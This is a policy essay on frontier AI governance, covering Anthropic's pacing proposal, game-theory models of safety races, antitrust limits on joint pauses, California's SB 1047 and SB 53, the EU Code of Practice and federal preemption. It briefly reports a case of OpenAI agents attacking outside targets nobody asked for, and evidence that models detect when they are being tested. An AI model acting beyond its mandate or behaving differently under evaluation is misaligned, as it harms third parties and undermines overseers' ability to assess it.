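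The Risk Reports opened part of Anthropic's reasoning to outside criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research and development, then issued an updated review that accounted for expected changes to the public version.

Anthropic returned to the subject in an essay that summer, writing that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It added that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify.

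### A two-company example

Simple game theory can show when a statement like that should reassure anyone. In this example, which uses invented numbers, two companies each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard or relax it. The table shows one company's payoffs under three sets of conditions, and the other company faces the same payoffs.

| This company | Its rival | Original payoffs | Relaxing alone pays 3 | Original payoffs, with a fine of 2 for relaxing |
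|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Relaxes | Keeps | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Keeps | Relaxes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relaxes | Relaxes | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, each company does better by relaxing its safeguard, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival keeps its safeguard, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival relaxes. Both companies therefore relax and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both kept their safeguards. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to keep the safeguard doesn't help, because each company does better by breaking it.

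Now suppose a company that relaxes its safeguard alone gets only 3, perhaps because customers punish it for being less careful. If its rival keeps the safeguard, keeping is now better, by 4 to 3. If its rival relaxes, relaxing is still better, by 2 to 1. Both keeping and both relaxing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. With these numbers, a company does better on average by keeping its safeguard if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one half. A public promise from the rival, or an inspector who confirms what the rival is doing, can be enough to raise the company's estimate above that level.

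The last column shows the original payoffs with a fine of 2 for any company that relaxes its rules. Keeping the rules now has the higher payoff in both cases, by 4 to 3 and by 1 to 0. But this assumes that the authorities catch every violation. If they catch only 40% of violations, the expected fine is 0.8, and relaxing is better again, by 4.2 to 4 and by 1.2 to 1. For a fine of 2 to make keeping the rules the better choice, the authorities have to catch more than half of violations.

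When Anthropic says it would slow down if others verifiably did, it in effect claims to be in the second situation. If that's true of every leading developer, verification may be all they need. If even one of them has the original payoffs, the others will only be able to use verification to see that it has relaxed its rules, and somebody will have to make relaxing them less attractive. Nobody outside the companies knows which set of payoffs is more accurate, and it may differ from company to company.

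*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a harsher contest, in which the first team to build a transformative AI wins everything. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's speed is its ability minus its safety. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 minus *e* if a rival does, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

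Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *d*, which makes winning worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* measures how much the follower minds losing. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so a leader that wants to stay ahead must keep its safety at or below that level. If the lead is 0.2 and both teams consider losing as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.8, the chance falls to 20%. The risk is highest when the teams are close in ability and strongly averse to losing to each other.

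In the paper's model, the danger surprisingly rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities and their own. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't tell whether cutting a corner will win it. This result covers only information about ability, and the teams have no way to make one team's safety depend on another's, so it isn't a general argument against openness among developers. In the two-company example, information about safeguards helps. Ideally, an outside inspector would confirm what a company is doing about safety without telling its rivals how good its next AI model is. Published test scores show rivals how good a model is but little about the company's safeguards.

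### The September 2026 proposals

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because, that July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He defined "pacing" as taking enough time to align and safeguard models and letting outsiders confirm it, and he specified that it did not mean halting training.

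Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with continuing, employee-like access, who would check that it followed its own safety practices. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment the same day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should set standards together while legislation caught up, and that evaluators would make this easier because they could check whether companies kept their promises.

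OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed publicly and said his company would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

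Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is a fair challenge to the pessimistic version of the example, in which no company keeps a safeguard alone, since companies do sometimes delay a product without a promise from anyone else. But delaying one launch hurts a company far less than falling behind for a year, and it was the longer slowdown that Amodei thought companies had to coordinate.

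There was some quick upward adjustment in September, but OpenAI matched the step that didn't require either company to slow down. Slowing down would be expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone had made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

Meta and xAI did sign a joint promise, the White House Accord, on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary newsletter hostile to the large developers, points out that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and sets no deadlines. It also argues that every signatory already had the four kinds of control the accord describes. If so, the companies that wanted more settled for a text that the least willing signatory could accept while changing almost nothing.

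By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's second essay. This is the company's own account, and it leaves open what such evaluators can see in practice. It is unclear whether OpenAI had let embedded evaluators in by December. Altman's pledge, as Outlook India reports it, included no starting date and no named evaluator, so it would be hard to say when OpenAI had broken it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test for promises about control. Under this test, a company should name the person who decides, give a date, publish a number that someone else can check, and either show that the power to stop a system has worked or admit that nobody has tried it.

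Amodei himself seems to have doubted that setting an example would be enough to get rivals to follow. His November essay outlined federal legislation that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI may improve itself. He would have had less reason to propose legislation if he had expected other companies to follow voluntarily.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

An agreement between AI companies to slow down together creates a legal problem in the United States, although any company may slow down on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. An agreement to limit output is a classic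 per se offence, and a joint pause closely resembles one.

Safety may be a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a closely monitored pause, because the risks are so severe and so many of the people exposed to them have no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation, and for triple damages if the company lost.

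He compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low because the companies have no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend legally than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

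A pause needs commitments, notice to the other companies, verification and some penalty for cheating. These features would also help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement. A fine of 2 solved the problem in the two-company example, but two competitors who privately agreed to fine each other for releasing products too early would be acting much like a cartel. If Congress imposed the fine, most of the antitrust problem would go away, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement with each other.

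Companies have more freedom to exchange technical information than to coordinate their pace of development. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this a useful model for sharing software vulnerabilities, reports of misuse and defensive techniques between AI developers. It treats discussion of release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as much riskier under antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly contrasts a collective promise to slow down with an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The law firm adds that embedded evaluators don't require competitors to coordinate. That may be another reason OpenAI could match that step within a day.

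AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was a little more encouraging. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern.

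Guidance was a more likely form of relief. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the two agencies were already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a company's planned arrangement. Neither the guidelines nor a letter would bind a private plaintiff or a state attorney general. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection to joint research, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial protection for pacing agreements.

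In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's antitrust panel was still debating what form any relief from antitrust law should take. Most of the experts in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The legal risk was already real by then, since a new lawsuit accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

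AI companies cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. If one member finds a new way around a model's safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers use it against them. The forum also publishes advice on testing and on writing safety frameworks. It has no authority over when members release their models, and members who tried to give it that authority would face the same antitrust problem as any other group of competitors.

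## How do company policies and laws shape each other?

Competitors who bind each other to safety rules risk an antitrust case, but a legislature can bind all of them at once. Legislators who have tried this drew heavily on policies the companies had already written. First, a few companies publish safety policies. Governments ask others to promise the same, and researchers compare the results and find gaps. A legislature then requires every large developer to have such a policy and penalizes those that break it, and companies rewrite their policies with the penalty in mind. In California, this process took a little over two years, including one failed attempt.

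### California's first attempt

In August 2024, three months after companies made their promises in Seoul, the California Legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

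The bill also gave the companies' own practices some legal weight. It required developers to take reasonable care, and a court would have considered whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similar models. If four of five leading developers had hired outside testers before each release, the fifth would have looked careless in court, even though the bill set no explicit rule about pre-release testers. But if the other four had stopped hiring testers, the fifth's protocol would have been comparable to theirs. The comparison was relevant but not conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

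Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" and wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did not.

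Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended "trust but verify". Developers know most about their models, so they should publish what they know, and independent people should be able to check it. The experts cited an index that scored 14 major developers on openness in 2024. The developers averaged 31% for information about how they reduced risks and 15% for information about the effects of their models in use. Many companies had published safety frameworks, but the experts wrote that it was too early to tell whether real accountability would follow.

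The companies' documents also supplied some of the evidence for regulation. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. By May, it had added those safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues cited this and similar reports from OpenAI and Google as signs that the risk had grown since the veto. The experts would have had less evidence without the tests that companies had promised to run and publish.

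### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill exactly a year after vetoing the first. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but a law was needed because some of them weren't reporting consistently or fully enough.

The main duties apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model above the 10^26 threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects. Four of these make up the basic routine: setting and testing capability thresholds, applying safeguards, reviewing those safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and using outside assessors. The other six are the security of unreleased models, responses to safety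 incidents, internal governance, risks from the company's own use of its models, the use of recognised standards, and updates to the framework.

On each subject, the developer only has to describe its approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The developer decides where to set a threshold, which tests show that a model has crossed it, and what safeguards are sufficient. It also decides how much outsiders take part and whether any test result would stop a release.

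These choices then bind the developer. If it fails to comply with its own framework, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

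Three invented developers show how much depends on the wording. Each finds that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

- Company A has promised to hold back such a model until outside testers have tried and failed to get around its safeguards. It releases the model early, so it has broken its framework and can be fined.
- Company B made the same promise but deletes it before the release. It has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and if it does, it has complied.
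- Company C only ever promised "appropriate" safeguards. The attorney general would struggle to prove that it broke its framework.

SB 1047 would have made Company C's approach harder. It would have required a protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 has no such rule. It therefore encourages companies to write vague frameworks, because a precise one gives the attorney general more ways to sue.

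Earlier versions of SB 53 were stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill. Some trade groups opposed it outright, and others opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The final law relies mostly on trust, although the experts had recommended both trust and verification.

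Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 doesn't fully explain why he accepted SB 53. His main complaint about SB 1047 was that it regulated models by size and cost, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and exempts companies with lower revenue from most of its duties. It requires a state department to recommend better definitions every year, but only legislators can adopt them. The larger differences are that SB 53 has no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no auditor and no special board, and its penalties are much smaller. The provisions missing from SB 53 and the larger penalties would have burdened developers most, so developers' opposition probably mattered at least as much as Newsom's doubts about thresholds.

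The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York enacted its own frontier AI law within months.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU worked in the opposite order. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but only in general terms. (The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.) The Code of Practice then had to set out what providers should do in practice.

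Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from over 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The participants included AI developers, small businesses, academics, safety specialists, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and revised the text after each round of comments. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained that AI developers got extra access through separate workshops with the drafters. The final text was due in May 2025 and arrived on 10 July. Technology companies wanted the Commission to delay enforcing the AI Act, but it refused at the time, according to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

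The Code's safety and security chapter took its basic design, with safeguards tied to tiers of capability, from company frameworks. The drafters then required much of what companies had left optional. Every signatory with a model in this class must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria set in advance, whereas some of the company frameworks that METR compared contained no conditions for halting deployment. The signatory must also send the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, and must usually bring in outside evaluators.

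The provider still writes the criteria for an acceptable risk, but it has to defend them to a regulator that also reads every other provider's criteria. California's attorney general has no comparable role.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | AI Act with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether a risk is acceptable | Developer, subject to a legal standard of reasonable care | Developer | Developer, and the Commission can challenge the result |
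| How specific the policy must be | Specific enough for an outsider to check | No set standard | Measurable tiers of risk |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Developer describes how it uses outsiders | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Who gets the full policy | Attorney general, on request | Nobody automatically; developers may redact the published version | AI Office |
| If the developer changes the policy | Publish the change within 30 days | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | Send the change and the reasons to the AI Office |
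| Maximum fine | 10% of training cost, then 30%, for the most serious violations | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the Californian maximum for one violation.

### Who signed the Code

A provider that doesn't sign the Code must find another way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies that declined would miss out on the legal certainty that signatories receive. Signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Under the Act, the Commission must consider a company's Code commitments when it sets a fine.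 The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to join the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The trade publication TechInformed reported that Meta refused, after calling the Code too restrictive and warning that it would take Europe down the wrong path. xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright as "overreach". No Chinese company was on the initial list.

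The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in its September 2026 version, still lists 21 full signatories plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed. Mistral AI has, although it never published the framework it had promised at Seoul. The prospect of a law is probably why Mistral signed, but the Code was also easier to comply with, because a company can give the AI Office its full framework in private and publish at most a summary.

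The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. This lets companies and the regulator settle unclear wording before anyone goes to court. It also gives the companies a regular say in how strict the Code turns out to be.

### The Commission's new powers

The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, at first cover only models that reached the European market after 2 August 2025. Models already on sale by that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to the press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A developer with an older model is therefore protected from fines for two years.

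An investigation normally starts with documents. The AI Office can first discuss the problem with the provider in a "structured dialogue". The Commission can then send a binding request that states its legal basis, the information it wants and a deadline. It can fine the provider for an incomplete or misleading reply, even if the model is safe. If the documents don't settle the question, the Commission can test the model, with independent experts if it wishes, and restrict it.

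Before August 2026, a developer could write its framework's thresholds mainly for customers, recruits and critics. Under these powers, an official can now ask for the test results behind a claim that a model fell below a threshold, and the developer has to answer.

### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 promised audits and outside evaluations, but the accord is voluntary and gives no agency the power to decide whether a company's audit was good enough. It is more like the Seoul commitments of 2024 than SB 53.

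Meta signed the accord but not the Code, and xAI signed the accord but only one chapter of the Code. Weaker texts are easier to sign, but SB 53 avoids this problem by applying to any developer above its thresholds, whether or not the developer agrees with it.

The most relevant federal step since then was President Trump's October task force, which was reportedly asked to consider a legal duty to disclose security breaches. If Congress created that duty, federal policy would move from promises to law, as California's did. The accord's effect on the companies is hard to judge because it has no deadlines to check. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, for example, can't be attributed to the accord, because the company had promised them more than two weeks before it.

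A company that advertises an audit it never carried out still takes a legal risk, because the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

### How laws change company policies

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set no capability threshold for manipulation. The version it published that September added one, for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Between the two versions, the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that companies must address, and Google signed it. Google DeepMind presented the addition as a product of its own research, and it had studied the subject for some time, so the Code may only have sped up a change the company was already going to make.

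OpenAI's case is clearer because the Code requires the company to study a risk that it had removed from its own framework. Its 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability, but the April 2025 version dropped the category and left the problem to other company policies. Three months later, the Code required signatories to assess harmful manipulation for models they offer in the EU, and OpenAI signed.

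Anthropic responded to SB 53 by dividing its rules between two documents. Until late 2025, the Responsible Scaling Policy was its main statement on catastrophic risk. In December, days before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept the older policy as a voluntary one. In February 2026, it removed the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy.

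Publishing two documents makes it easier to see which promises a company thinks the state can enforce. But the company can also put cautious promises in the compliance document and ambitious ones in the other, where breaking them may not lead to a fine. A court might not accept this division, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough to include both documents. The ban on misleading statements covers both in any case, but a company doesn't violate it by openly changing its mind.

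### When the company writes the rule and the state enforces it

SB 53 is a partial version of enforced self-regulation, which the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in 1982 and developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their scheme, each company writes rules to fit its own operations. After other interested groups have had a chance to comment, a public agency approves the rules or sends them back. The company also sets up an inspection unit independent of its managers, and government inspectors mainly check that the unit does its job. The state can punish a company that breaks one of its own rules.

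California adopted only the first and last parts of this scheme. Companies write the rules and the attorney general can punish violations, but no agency approves the rules and no independent unit has to inspect the company. The EU's version is closer to the original because the AI Office receives each framework and can challenge it, though a provider doesn't need the office to approve its framework before releasing a model.

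The best argument for enforced self-regulation is that companies have the knowledge and can update their rules quickly. Bommasani and colleagues reported new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a test may underestimate the harm a model could do after release. If legislators had written a fixed list of tests into SB 1047 in 2024, the list might already have been out of date. A developer that discovers the problem can change its tests within weeks.

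But companies don't always use what they know to protect the public. The same experts describe how tobacco companies suppressed research on smoking and how the energy industry documented the risks of climate change internally, though they add that AI companies need not have the same motives. Knowing how to measure a danger also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much of it the public should accept. A developer's engineers may be the best people to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to say that one chance in a thousand is low enough. Companies' knowledge is therefore a much stronger reason to let them design the tests than to let them set the acceptable level of risk.

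The main objection is that a company can set weak standards and later weaken them further. Supporters can answer that it has to do so in public. SB 53 requires a developer to justify every material change, and customers, employees, journalists and other governments can respond. This is a version of Lindblom's watchdog premise and has the same weakness, which is that someone has to notice the change, understand it and be able to penalize the company. If a company expects to earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, a $1 million fine won't stop it, although a scandal might.

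Requiring an agency to approve the rules is a stronger answer. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that agencies would struggle to approve separate rules for thousands of companies, and that some companies would write rules that helped them evade the law's purpose. The number of companies is much less of a problem in frontier AI, because a small team could read every published framework. An agency could also let companies strengthen their rules immediately and require approval only for changes that weaken them.

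That would close the gap Company B used in the example, but the agency would have to recognise when a new rule is weaker, which can be difficult. Suppose a developer replaces one biology test with another and calls the new one more accurate. The agency can't judge that claim without knowing how the model performs on both tests, and the developer may be the only one that has run them.

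## How do governments settle which of their rules apply?

From January 2027, a developer that offers the same model in California, New York, Illinois and France will have to comply with four frontier AI laws. Nobody is responsible for reconciling these laws. Governments can avoid conflicts by writing matching rules, as American states have largely done. One government can also override others, as the US federal government has been trying to do since 2025 through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress had not passed a preemption law by December 2026.

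### How three states came to share one law

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. New York's bill was considerably tougher. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the result as a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules.

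New York deliberately aligned the text of its RAISE Act with California's law. The amendment added thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the figures match California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators also moved oversight from the attorney general to a new office in the Department of Financial Services to match California's arrangement. They removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

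Legislators in several states already had similar ideas. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan would all make major developers publish safety protocols. It attributed the shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the third law built on the same template. It adds a major requirement that, from 2028, an independent auditor check each large developer's compliance every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require this. Advocates had wanted audits in the two earlier laws, but the provision was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.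 The 2028 start date gives auditors about a year and a half to learn how to do the work.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
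| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
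| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, except audits and some other duties |

The states didn't settle on the weakest version of every rule. New York gave up its large fines but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, much shorter than California's. Illinois adopted the same deadline, with an exception for urgent cases (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). Its fines (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*) are also the same as New York's. A developer with one incident team will probably work to the shortest deadline and send much the same report to all three states.

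The shared template has some support from people who are usually wary of regulation. In October, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws. The paper accepts mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that these laws could become a national standard in practice without action by Congress. It also notes that developers can choose to defer to federal laws or guidance. In California, for example, the state's emergency office can accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies both. In Illinois, SB 315 bars cities from regulating AI.

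Utah tried to join this group with HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February 2026 the White House sent state Senate leaders a letter opposing the bill, and it died in the Senate. The White House can't veto a state bill, and bills die for many reasons, but a letter from a Republican president carries more weight with Utah's Republican leaders than with Democrats in New York or Illinois. The states with frontier laws all have Democratic governors.

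### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override state law because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. A president or federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress or the Constitution. This is why the Trump administration, after failing to get a law through Congress, has relied mostly on lawsuits, money and persuasion.

The 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed.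 The Office of Rep. Matsui's *Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025) had urged the leaders of both chambers to keep a moratorium out of the bill.

Trump wanted one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of the money left over from a $42 billion federal broadband programme.

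One argument the order suggested for these lawsuits, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, is difficult to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. If California can set conditions on how farmers in Iowa keep pigs, it has a good case for asking AI companies to publish safety documents. The order also didn't deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

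In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the law it wanted from Congress. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still protect children and consumers, prosecute fraud, decide where data centres may go, and set rules for their own use of AI. Technology companies and investors praised the plan, while lawmakers in states with strict AI laws criticised it, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported. AI development does have interstate effects, since a developer trains a model once and people everywhere use it. But that is a much stronger reason for having a federal rule than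 for having no rule until Congress writes one.

The June executive order on advanced AI did little to settle which rules apply. Its early-access scheme is voluntary, so it created no federal duty that a state law could conflict with.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered a compromise between opponents and supporters of state regulation. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would face federal rules on safety frameworks and incidents, and licensed private organisations would audit them twice a year. CAISI,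 the Commerce Department's testing centre, would oversee the auditors. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. That is ten times CAISI's 2026 budget.

Business groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, but the AFL-CIO labour federation and consumer organisations objected to its preemption clause. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

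OpenAI proposed a similar trade, which it called "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that already complies with those laws would give up very little and would gain protection from new state duties, such as the audit requirement Illinois had just added.

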